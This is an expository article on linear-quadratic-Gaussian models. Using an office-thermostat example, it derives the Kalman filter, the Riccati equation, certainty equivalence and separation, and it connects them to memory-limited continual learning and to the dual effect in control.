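# Linear-quadratic-Gaussian models of agents that learn with limited information

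## The linear-quadratic-Gaussian model and what it asks of an agent

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model describes an agent that tries to follow or steer a changing quantity that it can measure only imperfectly. The agent can be a thermostat, an autopilot, a firm that plans its production or a program that forecasts prices. The model's name lists its assumptions. The quantity changes linearly from one moment to the next, the agent is penalized for errors and effort in proportion to their squares, and the random disturbances follow the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Real problems seldom meet all these assumptions exactly, but the assumptions make it possible to derive the best possible agent in a few lines of algebra. One can then work out how much worse the agent does when it sees less, remembers less or knows less about its surroundings.

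### The equations

Picture an office in a building whose central plant pulls every room back towards 20 degrees. The occupant has a cheap thermometer and a small unit that can heat or cool. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the room is off 20 at hour t. Then

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

The *state* x(t) is the hidden quantity. The share of a deviation that remains after an hour is a, so with a = 0.8 the central plant removes a fifth of it. The action u(t) is the setting of the occupant's unit, positive for heating and negative for cooling, and b is the number of degrees that one notch adds. The process noise w(t) is everything else that warms or cools the room, such as sunshine, an open door or a crowded meeting. The thermometer shows y(t), which differs from x(t) by the observation noise v(t). Both noises have mean zero and are independent of each other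 and from hour to hour; w has variance q and v has variance r. Each hour the occupant reads y(t) and chooses u(t), and then the next disturbance arrives.

The agent's aim is to minimise the long-run average of

E[ x(t)² + λ u(t)² ]

where E denotes the expected value and λ is the price of effort relative to discomfort. Squaring makes two degrees off four times as bad as one, and makes too warm exactly as bad as too cold. For an office that is reasonable near 20 degrees and rather silly at 45.

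Some agents cannot affect the state x(t). A forecaster cannot change the weather, for example, so b = 0. The agent's only output is a guess x̂(t), and its loss is (x(t) − x̂(t))². This is the tracking problem, the simplest of the linear-quadratic-Gaussian models.

The running example has a = 0.8, q = 0.68 and r = 1. Suppose first that the occupant leaves the unit off. Each hour the deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so its variance shrinks to 0.64 of what it was, and the new disturbance adds 0.68. The two effects balance when the variance S satisfies S = 0.64 S + 0.68, which gives S = 0.68/0.36 = 1.89, or a typical deviation of about 1.4 degrees. Without a thermometer, an agent's best guess is 20 degrees every hour, with a mean squared error of 1.89. Taking a single thermometer reading as the estimate reduces the error to 1. Estimating the deviation from 20 degrees as 65% of the measured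 deviation reduces it further, to 0.65, because extreme readings are partly due to thermometer error. Past readings also help, but older ones help less, because only about half of a deviation is left after three hours and about a tenth after ten.

The same equations work for many quantities at once. For a whole floor of offices, x(t) becomes a list of deviations, one per room, and matrices replace the numbers:

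x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

The off-diagonal entries of A describe heat that leaks through shared walls. B specifies which unit warms which room, and C specifies which rooms have a thermometer. The noise variances become covariance matrices Q and R, and the cost becomes xᵀMx + uᵀNu for two weight matrices M and N. Control textbooks often use Q and R for the cost weights instead. Because heat leaks through the walls, readings next door carry some information about a room without a thermometer.

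### Two things called learning

"Learning" has two meanings in this field, and writers do not always say which one they intend. The occupant may want to find out how warm the room is now, which engineers call estimation or filtering. Or the occupant may want to find out how the room behaves, such as how fast the central plant works and how much one notch changes the temperature, which engineers call system identification.

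The agent must keep estimating the state because a new disturbance adds 0.68 of variance every hour. Identification can end, or nearly end, once the record is long enough, because a and b are constants. The standard LQG model involves only estimation, since its agent knows A, B, C and all the noise variances from the start. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, so the "learning" in its title is estimation. If the unknown a were treated as another component of the state, the next state would contain a times x, a product of two unknowns. The model would then no longer be linear, and the exact solution would no longer apply.

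### Memory, measured in bits

An agent's *agent state*, S(t), is whatever it carries from one step to the next. If the agent updates step by step, S(t+1) can depend only on S(t), the latest action and the new reading y(t+1), and the agent's output can depend on the past only through S(t). The occupant's agent state might be the current best guess of the temperature, kept as one number on a notepad.

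A limit on that memory needs a unit of measurement, and counting numbers on the notepad will not do, because a single real number has endless decimals and could encode the whole history of readings. The usual unit comes from information theory. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H, the entropy, is the uncertainty in bits, and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. Take a lamp in another room that is equally likely to be on or off. A reliable report of its condition carries exactly one bit. A report that is right nine times out of ten carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right half the time carries nothing. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

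For Gaussian variables, the information gained in bits is ½ log₂ of the variance before divided by the variance after, so one bit cuts the variance to a quarter. In the running example, one bit would reduce the variance of the room's temperature from 1.89 to 0.47. A single thermometer reading, with no earlier readings, reduces it only to 0.65, so it provides about 0.77 bits.

Researchers limit an agent's information in two ways, with different consequences. An intake limit caps the new information about the state that the agent takes in at each step. A memory limit caps the total information about the past that the agent state holds, so that I(S(t); H(t)) ≤ B, where H(t) is everything the agent has observed and B is a number of bits. A room's occupant who only glances at the thermometer but forgets nothing has an intake limit, while one who reads it carefully but can write down only a rounded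 figure has a memory limit. If the room's temperature is unknown but never changes, an occupant with an intake limit of one bit per hour can cut the remaining variance to a quarter every hour and ends up knowing the temperature almost perfectly. With a memory limit of one bit, the variance never falls below a quarter of its starting value, however many readings the occupant takes.

Both limits apply to averages, so they are looser than the limits of real hardware. An agent under a mutual-information cap of B bits may hold more than B on some occasions and less on others, whereas a chip with B bits of memory can never hold more. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the cap is a relaxation of the hard limit, and the gap between the two closes only at large scale.

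### Why the problem has an exact solution

The model is tractable for three reasons. First, if the agent's uncertainty about the room is Gaussian, it remains Gaussian after an hour of linear change and after a noisy reading, so a mean and a variance describe it completely. Second, when the agent picks the best action now, the cost of everything that follows is still a quadratic function of the state, plus a constant, so the same calculation can be repeated one step further back. Third, the Gaussian *rate-distortion function*, the fewest bits needed to keep the average error below a given level, has an explicit formula. Describing a Gaussian quantity of variance S with mean squared error D takes ½ log₂(S/D) bits. Most other distributions have no formula this simple. The classical theory needs only the first two facts, while the theory of limited agents also needs the third.

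### Paint, rockets and forecasts

The model has no single inventor, but part of it came from work on scheduling production at a paint factory. In the early 1950s, a military-funded team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh wanted rules that a production manager could use to set output and workforce each month. Future demand for paint was uncertain, and working with its full probability distribution took more data and computing than anyone had. According to the economist Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, the team got around this by choosing a form for the costs that suited the mathematics. Charles Holt and Herbert Simon conjectured in 1954 that with a quadratic cost the planner would need only the expected demand, and Simon proved it in 1956. Calculating the constants of the resulting rule took three man-hours on a desk calculator, and each monthly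 decision took five minutes. The team compared the rule with six years of the factory's records and estimated that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Estimating the costs at double or half their true value raised the total by only 11%.

Simon coined the term "certainty equivalence" for his result that the planner acts on the expected values as if they were certain. The econometrician Henri Theil had found something similar in 1954, according to the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) extended the idea to plans over several periods, where it holds for the first action the planner takes.

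The estimation half came from engineering. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, gave the step-by-step procedure now named after him for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, and showed that estimating and steering are mathematically dual problems. Engineers needed both halves to work on the paths of space vehicles. In the same year John Muth, a junior member of the Carnegie group, found that a popular rule of thumb for forecasting sales, a running average that gives recent months more weight, is optimal when sales are a random walk plus noise. That case is the tracking problem above with a = 1.

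The paint factory work also led to two opposed ideas in economics about how rational people are. Simon concluded that real decision makers have limited computing power and simplify accordingly, which he called bounded rationality. Muth concluded that economic models assumed too little rationality, and proposed rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's forecasts match, on average, those of the relevant economic theory. Economists who followed Muth kept the linear-quadratic form because it separates forecasting from acting on forecasts, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* explains. The forecasting rule depends only on the environment, and the rule for acting on forecasts depends only on preferences and technology, so if a government changes the environment, the analyst has to redo only the forecasting rule.

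### Small agents in a big world

The newest users of the model study continual learning, the design of machine-learning systems that keep learning after deployment. They use it partly because it is one of the few settings in which the effect of a limited memory can be computed exactly. Most of them start from the framework in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, subject to a cap on computation per step. Because of the cap, the agent cannot reread its whole history every time it acts, so it must rely on a compact agent state that holds a limited amount of information. Even simple tasks are affected by this limit. To predict a biased coin, the agent needs only the running average of past flips, but the number of possible averages grows with every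 flip, so a fixed memory cannot store the exact figure forever.

Kumar and colleagues use this set-up to derive a different view of forgetting. Much of the field tests whether a system still remembers its old tasks, but their objective does not penalize losing information that will never matter again. The penalty splits exactly into two parts: forgetting, which is useful information that was in the previous agent state but is missing from the current one, and implasticity, which is useful information in the latest observation that never entered the agent state.

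They illustrate the split with a tracking problem. A hidden quantity decays by a factor η each step and receives Gaussian shocks that hold its long-run variance at 1. The agent stores one number and moves it towards each new observation by a fraction α, the step size. To model limited memory, they add just enough Gaussian noise to the stored number to hold its mutual information with the history at a chosen cap. The running example, divided by its long-run standard deviation, belongs to this family with η = 0.8, apart from a shift in the timing of the readings. Over most of the range, a larger step size means more forgetting and less implasticity, and the best step size gets smaller as the hidden quantity changes more slowly. Surprisingly, the best step size does not depend on the cap. An agent with a tiny memory should weigh new evidence against old just as an agent with unlimited memory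 does, and store the result more coarsely.

The monograph acknowledges that the right step size depends on η, so the agent must either know η or learn it, and whatever it uses to learn η would also take up memory. The analysis counts the memory needed for learning in the first sense but not in the second.

This work builds on Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big-world hypothesis (2024), which holds, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. If so, an agent may have reason to keep learning even in a world that follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues give the example of electricity prices that follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large enough system can learn both patterns and stop learning, but a small one that can hold only one must relearn the other each time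 the season changes. The economist Leung, in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, reaches a related conclusion for people with bounded memory. The best way to learn is almost Bayesian when the problem is small relative to memory, but it can be quite different in a big world, where habits that look like mistakes, such as ignoring correlations, can be optimal.

Not everyone accepts that an agent will always be too small for its world. The rival platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is that larger models converge on the same representation of reality. On that view, an agent could eventually grow big enough, and the theory of small agents would apply only until then.

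By one published standard, the world of an LQG model is not very big. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) require error to fall as a power of capacity, so that each tenfold increase in memory cuts it by the same factor. In the scalar system, each extra bit of memory cuts the avoidable error to a quarter, so after about ten bits there is almost nothing left to gain. They also prefer worlds in which an agent with unlimited memory would eventually finish learning while a limited one would have to continue. In the office, fresh disturbances prevent both agents from finishing. The vector form comes closer to the power-law requirement, since a state with a great many components whose variances tail off slowly does produce a power law, but neither agent finishes learning there either.

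*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) objects to the information cap itself. It argues that the cap is hard to measure and enforce except in agents and environments simple enough to analyse, and that an imposed limit fits poorly with a field that has made much of its progress by scaling up. It replaces the cap with an agent that is part of the environment's computation, and so is always smaller than the environment. The objection about measurement does not apply within the LQG model, where a formula gives the information in the agent state. No such formula exists for a neural network with billions of parameters, so extending a result like the constant step size to such a network is only a conjecture.

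## How the optimal agent tracks a changing quantity

Suppose the office occupant leaves the heating unit off and only wants the best possible estimate of the room's temperature each hour. The occupant knows the constants of the running example (a = 0.8, q = 0.68, r = 1) and gets one thermometer reading an hour. The Kalman filter computes this estimate using only the previous estimate and the new reading. Its derivation relies on one fact about Gaussian distributions.

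### Combining a prediction with a reading

Just before looking at the thermometer, the occupant has a prediction p of the room's deviation from 20 degrees. The uncertainty around p is Gaussian with variance P. The thermometer then shows y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any deviation x after the reading is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing y if x were the true deviation. Both factors are bell curves, so the product is proportional to

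exp[ −(x − p)²/(2P) ] · exp[ −(y − x)²/(2r) ]

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum of two quadratic functions of x is another quadratic function of x. The new distribution is therefore Gaussian as well. Its width depends only on the coefficient of x², which is −½(1/P + 1/r), so the variance after the reading is

Σ = 1/(1/P + 1/r) = Pr/(P + r)

The mean lies at the peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero. There (x − p)/P = (y − x)/r, and solving for x gives

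x̂ = p + K(y − p), with K = P/(P + r)

The difference y − p is the surprise in the reading, and the *Kalman gain* K is the share of it that the occupant adds to the prediction. The mean is linear in y because the slope of a quadratic is linear. The variance does not depend on y because y moves the peak of the curve without changing its width.

Anderson and Moore (1979), in *Optimal Filtering*, prove the same two facts for vectors and point out that the second is special to the Gaussian case. If the thermometer stuck one hour in ten and then showed a random number, the remaining uncertainty would depend on the reading. A reading close to the prediction would make the occupant more confident, while one 15 degrees away would leave the occupant unsure whether the temperature had really changed or the thermometer had stuck.

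The mean is also the right number to report. As Wen and colleagues show in an appendix, the expected squared error of any guess g splits into two parts:

E[(x − g)²] = Σ + (x̂ − g)²

The occupant cannot do anything about the first part, and choosing g = x̂ removes the second.

### One hour after another

To repeat the calculation every hour, the occupant needs a new prediction each time. If last hour's estimate was x̂(t) with variance Σ(t), the prediction for the next hour is

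p(t+1) = a x̂(t), with variance P(t+1) = a²Σ(t) + q

The old variance shrinks to a² times its previous value, because the central plant removes part of any deviation, including the part the occupant doesn't know about. The new disturbance then adds q. The occupant corrects the prediction by K times the difference between the reading and the prediction. If the heating unit is on, the prediction gains the term b u(t), but the added heat doesn't affect the variance because the occupant knows exactly how much the unit added.

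The first hour is the single-reading case, with p = 0 and P = 1.89, so the gain and the remaining variance are both 0.65. The variance before the second reading is 0.64 × 0.65 + 0.68 = 1.10, which gives a gain of 0.52. By the fourth hour the values have settled, to two decimals, at a variance of 1 before each reading, a gain of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 after it. Using past readings has cut the error variance from 0.65 to 0.5, so the estimate is typically off by about √0.5 ≈ 0.7 degrees.

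The settled value of P is the one that reproduces itself from one hour to the next:

P = a² · Pr/(P + r) + q

This is the scalar form of the *Riccati equation*. The fraction is the variance left after a reading, a² is the factor by which that variance shrinks over the following hour, and q is the variance added by new disturbances. In the running example the equation becomes P² − 0.32P − 0.68 = 0. Its solutions are 1 and −0.68, and since a variance can't be negative, P = 1.

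The agent's long-run uncertainty does not depend on how uncertain it is at the start. Anderson and Moore prove this for any stable system by a squeezing argument. An agent that starts out more uncertain than another never becomes the less uncertain of the two. An agent that starts with zero variance becomes steadily more uncertain, up to a limit, and one that starts with a huge variance comes down to the same limit. Any other agent's variance stays between theirs, so it converges to that limit too.

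The agent can track even an unstable quantity with bounded error variance, because each reading alone gives an estimate with variance r, so the variance after a reading cannot exceed r. If a were 1.2, the room's temperature would drift further and further from 20 degrees, but the occupant's error variance would settle at 0.61. Without a thermometer, the error variance would grow forever.

### Five readings

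Suppose that the gain has settled at 0.5 and that the last estimate happened to be exactly 20 degrees, a deviation of zero. The next five readings, which are invented, lead to these estimates:

| Hour | Prediction | Reading | Surprise | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.5 | −1.02 | 1.01 |
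| 5 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The reading of 3.0 in the third hour moves the estimate only to 1.9, and the next reading brings it most of the way back. Substituting each estimate into the next gives the last one in terms of the readings alone:

0.90 = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 3.0 + 0.032 × 1.2 + 0.0128 × 2.0

Each reading counts 0.4 times as much as the one after it. In general the factor is a(1 − K), because every hour the old estimate is multiplied by a, and then by 1 − K when the new reading is added with weight K. *Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) writes the filter as an exponentially weighted sum of past observations. In the office the weights add up to 0.83 instead of 1, which pulls the estimate towards 20 degrees, the temperature the central plant pulls the room towards. If a were 1, the weights would add up to exactly 1, and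 the filter would be Muth's running average.

In a correctly tuned filter, the surprises have mean zero and variance P + r, which is 2 here, and are uncorrelated from one hour to the next. If one positive surprise made another more likely, the occupant could improve the next prediction by raising it, so the filter would have left some information unused. Anderson and Moore recommend checking the surprises for these properties as the main test of whether a running filter still fits its system.

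### Accuracy known in advance

The variances and the gain do not depend on the readings, so the occupant can calculate them before taking any, and can therefore judge a thermometer before buying it. A thermometer with half the typical error (r = 0.25) would cut the variance of the estimate from 0.5 to 0.19, and the occupant should then give each surprise a weight of 0.76.

The calculation assumes that the timing and quality of the readings are fixed beforehand. If the occupant looks at the thermometer only when the last reading was alarming, the variance depends on the data. Anderson and Moore show that the filter's equations still hold, but the occupant has to calculate the variance as the readings come in.

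### The gain as a learning rate

Psychologists and neuroscientists know the gain as a learning rate, because it determines how far one surprise moves an estimate. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, describe a learner who tracks how much reward to expect when that amount drifts over time. They call the process noise volatility and the observation noise stochasticity. More volatility calls for a higher learning rate, because old information goes out of date sooner, and more stochasticity calls for a lower one, because each outcome is less informative. For the two levels of each that they use in their simulations, with a = 1, the Riccati equation gives these steady gains:

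| | Observation noise r = 1 | Observation noise r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Process noise q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Process noise q = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The gain depends only on the ratio of the two noises, so tripling both leaves it unchanged. An agent that does not know the size of each noise has trouble setting its gain, because both make the readings vary more, but volatility should make it learn faster and stochasticity should make it learn slower. Piray and Daw note that the readings still help distinguish the two, since volatility makes successive readings more alike and stochasticity makes them less alike.

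When a = 1 and observation noise dominates, the optimal gain is roughly the standard deviation of the process noise divided by that of the observation noise, as *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* points out. The approximation is within 30% of the true gain once the observation noise has more than twice the standard deviation of the process noise. It does not apply to the office, where the central plant provides a second source of information. With a very noisy thermometer (r = 100), the approximation gives a gain of 0.08, but the optimal gain is 0.018 because the occupant does better to rely on the plant.

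Moderate errors in the gain cost little. An occupant who always uses a weight g in place of the optimal K has an error variance of

[(1 − g)² q + g² r] / [1 − a²(1 − g)²]

With g = 0.5 this is 0.5. With g = 0.4 or 0.6 it is about 5% higher, and with g = 0.3 it is 23% higher. An agent can therefore perform nearly optimally without knowing the noise levels precisely, and it is hard to tell from its accuracy whether its learning rate is exactly right.

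### Learning something that stays put

The gain stays at 0.5 in the office because each hour's new disturbance restores the uncertainty that the last reading removed. If the room's temperature never changed (a = 1, q = 0), each reading would reduce the uncertainty further. Starting from a variance of 1, with r = 1, the occupant would have a variance of 1/(n+1) after n readings. The gain on the nth reading would also be 1/(n+1), so the hundredth reading would move the estimate by only about 1% of the surprise. The estimate would be close to a plain average of all the readings.

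This rule is best for a fixed quantity but works badly for one that is wrongly assumed to be fixed. Suppose the temperature takes a small random step every hour, with a variance of 0.01, while the occupant still assumes it is constant. After 1,000 readings, the occupant's equations give an error variance of 0.001, but the actual variance is about 3.3 and keeps growing in proportion to time. An occupant who allowed for the steps would use a gain of about 0.1 and have an error variance of about 0.1. Anderson and Moore call the first occupant's failure divergence and say that such a filter has "learned the wrong state". Its gain has fallen too low for new readings to correct its estimate.

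Anderson and Moore list several remedies. The engineer can assume more process noise than there seems to be, which keeps the gain from falling to zero. The engineer can also give recent readings extra weight or set a floor under the gain, though Anderson and Moore consider the floor somewhat crude. All of these lose some accuracy when the quantity really is constant. Assuming too much noise is at least cautious, because the actual error variance is no larger than the calculated one if the true noise variances and starting uncertainty are no larger than the assumed ones.

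### Several quantities at once

In the vector form of the model, the estimate x̂ is a list as well, and P and Σ are covariance matrices. Their diagonal entries are the uncertainties about single rooms, and the off-diagonal entries describe how errors in different rooms go together. The prediction is A x̂(t) + B u(t), and its covariance is

P(t+1) = A Σ(t) Aᵀ + Q

Here A Σ(t) Aᵀ is the old uncertainty after an hour of leaking through the walls and being pulled back by the central plant, and Q is the new disturbance. The gain, with time labels left out, is

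K = P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

The matrix P Cᵀ contains the covariances between the errors in every room and the surprises on every thermometer. The matrix in brackets is the covariance of the surprises themselves, which come partly from errors in the prediction and partly from thermometer noise. Dividing one by the other, which for matrices means multiplying by the inverse, tells the agent how much to change each room's estimate for each surprise. The correction and the remaining covariance are then

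x̂ = p + K(y − C p)

Σ = P − K C P

where p is the predicted list and C p is what the thermometers would show if the prediction were right and they had no noise.

An occupant estimates the temperatures of two rooms but has a thermometer only in the first. If P has variances of 1 and 1.2 and a covariance of 0.4, and r = 1, the gain is 0.5 for the first room and 0.2 for the second. When the thermometer reads one degree warmer than predicted, the occupant raises the estimate for the first room by 0.5 degrees and the estimate for the second by 0.2 degrees. The variance for the second room falls only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.12.

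Putting the steps together gives the full Riccati equation for the settled covariance:

P = A P Aᵀ − A P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + R)⁻¹ C P Aᵀ + Q

The first term is the uncertainty before the last reading, carried forward an hour. The second is the uncertainty that reading removed, also carried forward, and Q is the uncertainty that disturbances have added since. The equation has no simple closed-form solution for most matrices, but a computer can solve it by starting from any covariance and repeating the predict-and-correct steps until the result stops changing. When the system is unstable, this works only if every component that does not die away by itself affects the readings, directly or through other components, and the disturbances reach each such component.

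### What the agent has to remember

Two occupants of identical rooms start from the same estimate, zero, with the same settled gain. One reads 2.0 and then 1.2, and the other reads −3.0 and then 3.2. Both end up with an estimate of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5. From then on they should make the same forecasts if they see the same new readings, and their earlier readings can't improve either forecast. A real person in the second room would suspect the thermometer, but an agent in this model takes r as given, so it has no reason to.

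The estimate and the variance describe the whole distribution of the state, which here is the room's temperature. The occupants can use them to answer any question about it, such as how likely it is to be above 22 degrees (about 8%). The variance follows the same schedule whatever the readings are, so the agent does not have to learn it from them. Once the variance has settled, the agent only has to carry the estimate from one hour to the next. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, meaning that the full record of readings would add nothing to it.

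In the vector case, the summary is one number per component of the state. For ten offices, the agent state is ten numbers, regardless of how many thermometers the floor has or how long the record is. However, the state needs enough components to describe the world accurately. If sunny hours come in runs, the disturbances are no longer independent from hour to hour, and an occupant who remembers only the temperature loses useful information. Making sunshine a second component of the state solves this, and the occupant then has two numbers to remember.

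## How the optimal agent acts on its estimate

So far the heating unit has stayed off. Now suppose the occupant uses it, one notch changes the temperature by one degree (b = 1), and λ = 1, so a setting of one notch is penalized as much as being one degree away from 20. A stronger setting takes more effort now but leaves a smaller deviation for later hours. The best compromise is easiest to find when the occupant sees the deviation x exactly and leaves after a fixed number of hours.

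### Working backwards from the last hour

In the last hour an action costs effort and brings no benefit, because it changes the temperature only after the occupant has gone. The occupant leaves the unit off and pays x². One hour earlier, the expected cost of an action u is

x² + u² + E[(0.8x + u + w)²] = x² + u² + (0.8x + u)² + 0.68

The disturbance w has mean zero, so it adds its variance of 0.68 to the expected cost whatever the occupant does. Setting the slope with respect to u to zero gives u = −0.4x, and the cost becomes 1.32x² + 0.68. This is again a multiple of x² plus a constant, so the occupant can repeat the calculation for the hour before.

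The method is called dynamic programming. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *Linear quadratic regulator*, illustrate it with the cheapest air route from San Francisco to New York. A traveller who knows the lowest fare to New York from every intermediate city only has to add the price of each first flight to the lowest fare from where it lands, and compare the totals. In the office, temperatures take the place of cities, and the *cost-to-go* is the lowest expected cost from a given temperature onwards.

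Suppose that the cost-to-go from the next hour is c x² plus a constant. Completing the square shows that, for any x and u,

x² + λu² + c(ax + bu)² = c′x² + (λ + b²c)(u + Lx)²

with L = abc/(λ + b²c) and c′ = 1 + a²cλ/(λ + b²c)

The best action is u = −Lx, which makes the last term zero. What remains is c′x² plus a constant, so a quadratic cost-to-go stays quadratic however many hours one goes back. In the running example the numbers settle quickly:

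| Hours before the end | Control gain L | Cost-to-go coefficient c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.320 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 1.364 |
| 3 | 0.462 | 1.369 |
| Many | 0.462 | 1.370 |

Except near the end, the occupant sets the unit to 0.46 notches of cooling for every degree above 20, or the same amount of heating for every degree below. About 34% of a deviation remains after an hour, compared with 80% when the unit is off. If there were no penalty on effort, the occupant would use a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.46 and cancel the whole predicted deviation. If the penalty were ten times larger, the gain would be 0.14.

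The settled coefficient solves c = a²cλ/(c + λ) + 1 when b = 1. This is the Riccati equation of the filter, with λ in place of the observation noise r and 1, the weight on discomfort, in place of the process noise q. It is the duality between estimating and steering that Kalman found. Expensive effort makes the occupant respond weakly to a deviation, just as a noisy thermometer makes the occupant respond weakly to a surprise. For a whole floor of offices, a matrix Γ replaces c, and the rule becomes

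L = (N + BᵀΓB)⁻¹ BᵀΓA

Γ = M + AᵀΓA − AᵀΓB (N + BᵀΓB)⁻¹ BᵀΓA

where M and N are the weights on discomfort and effort.

### Splitting the cost

The real occupant has only the estimate x̂. To find out what that changes, take the completed square with c at its settled value. The expected value of c x(t+1)² is that of c(ax(t) + bu(t))², plus cq for the new disturbance. Substituting this and rearranging gives, for every hour,

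E[x(t)² + λu(t)²] = cq + (λ + b²c) E[(u(t) + Lx(t))²] + c E[x(t)²] − c E[x(t+1)²]

When one adds up many hours, the last term of each hour cancels the term before it in the next hour. The long-run average cost of any policy that keeps the temperature within bounds is therefore

cq + (λ + b²c) × the average of E[(u + Lx)²]

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove the vector version this way in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*. The formula so far does not depend on how the occupant chooses u.

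Now write the true deviation as x = x̂ + e, where e is the error of the estimate. The occupant knows u and x̂, and the error averages to zero whatever the readings were, so

E[(u + Lx)²] = E[(u + Lx̂)²] + L²Σ

The occupant can remove the part that depends on the estimate by choosing u = −Lx̂. The error part, L²Σ, would be out of reach only if no action could change Σ. Subtracting the filter's equations from the room's shows that this is so:

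e(t+1) = (1 − K)(a e(t) + w(t)) − K v(t+1)

The action has dropped out, since the occupant's prediction already allows for it.

This proves *separation*, which means an engineer can design the best estimator without knowing the costs, design the best controller without knowing how accurate the thermometer is, and then combine them. It also extends Simon's *certainty equivalence* from uncertain future demand to an uncertain present temperature, because the gain L does not depend on either noise variance or on the uncertainty Σ. Certainty equivalence is the narrower property, since an agent could act on its estimate alone but use a smaller gain than a fully informed agent would. Separation also holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise if the agent computes the correct mean, but it can fail when the agent's memory is limited.

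### What the thermometer is worth

In the running example cq is 1.37 × 0.68 = 0.93. This is the average hourly cost for an occupant with perfect sight, who still has to deal with each new disturbance. The price of noisy sight is (1 + c)L²Σ = 0.507 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the best occupant with the ordinary thermometer pays 1.18 an hour. Dividing each total into discomfort and effort gives:

| | Discomfort | Effort | Total |
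|---|---|---|---|
| Unit off | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Noisy thermometer | 1.06 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| Perfect sight | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

The occupant with the noisy thermometer uses the unit less than the one who sees the temperature exactly, even though both follow the same rule. This is because the filter has already pulled the first occupant's estimates towards 20 degrees. Using a smaller control gain as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

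An occupant without a thermometer always estimates 20 degrees and so never adjusts the unit. The error variance is then 1.89, which adds a loss of 0.507 × 1.89 = 0.96 to the 0.93 expected with perfect readings. The total, 1.89, matches the loss from doing nothing. The better thermometer of the previous section, which cut the variance to 0.19, would lower the loss from estimation error from 0.25 to 0.10. In the model of Maynard-Zhang and colleagues, the reading arrives only after the agent has acted. The occupant would then act with an error variance of 1, and the loss from estimation error would be 0.51, twice as much as when the reading comes first.

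On a floor with several rooms, the factor 0.507 becomes the matrix Lᵀ(N + BᵀΓB)L, which weights errors in each direction. An error about a room that no unit can affect, directly or through the walls, has zero weight because correcting it would not change any action.

### Why the agent never explores

Suppose the occupant is unsure and turns the unit five notches above the best setting to see what happens. The next reading is about five degrees higher than it would have been, as the occupant expected. Subtracting the five degrees leaves a surprise with the same distribution as before, so the variance of the estimate is still 0.5 and the occupant learns nothing extra about the temperature. By the cost formula, the experiment adds (1 + c) × 25 = 59 to the expected total, or about 50 hours' worth of ordinary costs.

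In the early 1960s the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that an action can both steer a system and reveal something about it. An action has a *dual effect* if, besides moving the state, it affects how uncertain the agent will be later. Actions in an LQG model have no dual effect because the variance follows a schedule fixed before the first reading, so the best agent never gives up comfort for information.

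The optimal agent learns from every reading, but only passively. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguish a feedback policy, which responds to readings as they arrive, from a closed-loop policy, which also takes into account what later readings could reveal. Only a closed-loop policy can be actively adaptive, and only if there is a dual effect. In the LQG model, the two kinds of policy lead to the same behaviour.

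Bar-Shalom and Tse also stated a general theorem. For linear dynamics, quadratic cost and any type of sensor, certainty equivalence is optimal for all cost weights if and only if actions cannot change the covariance of the estimation error. The "if" half holds, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the proof of the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. Applied to the office, the counterexample has a thermometer that shows nothing in the first hour and, in the second, only whether the room is above or below 20 degrees. The estimate in the first hour is 20, so the certainty-equivalent occupant leaves the unit off, and the second reading then removes about 64% of the variance. A strong push would make that reading nearly useless, because the room would almost certainly be on the side the occupant had pushed it towards.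 The action has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence is still optimal because the action it prescribes is also the most informative one.

Derpich and Yüksel weaken the old condition. They require only that the error not depend on which policy the agent chooses from a set that includes the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. For example, a thermometer that fails only at 60 degrees does no harm if no policy in that set lets the room get that hot.

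### Curiosity in linear Gaussian models

The missing dual effect is a problem for researchers who want to use the model to study curiosity. Many of them work in active inference, a framework that began as an account of how brains process information. Agents in this framework minimise *expected free energy*, so they prefer actions whose expected observations match their goals and actions with a large expected information gain, meaning the mutual information between the hidden state and the next observation. Researchers generally assumed that such an agent would always have some drive to explore.

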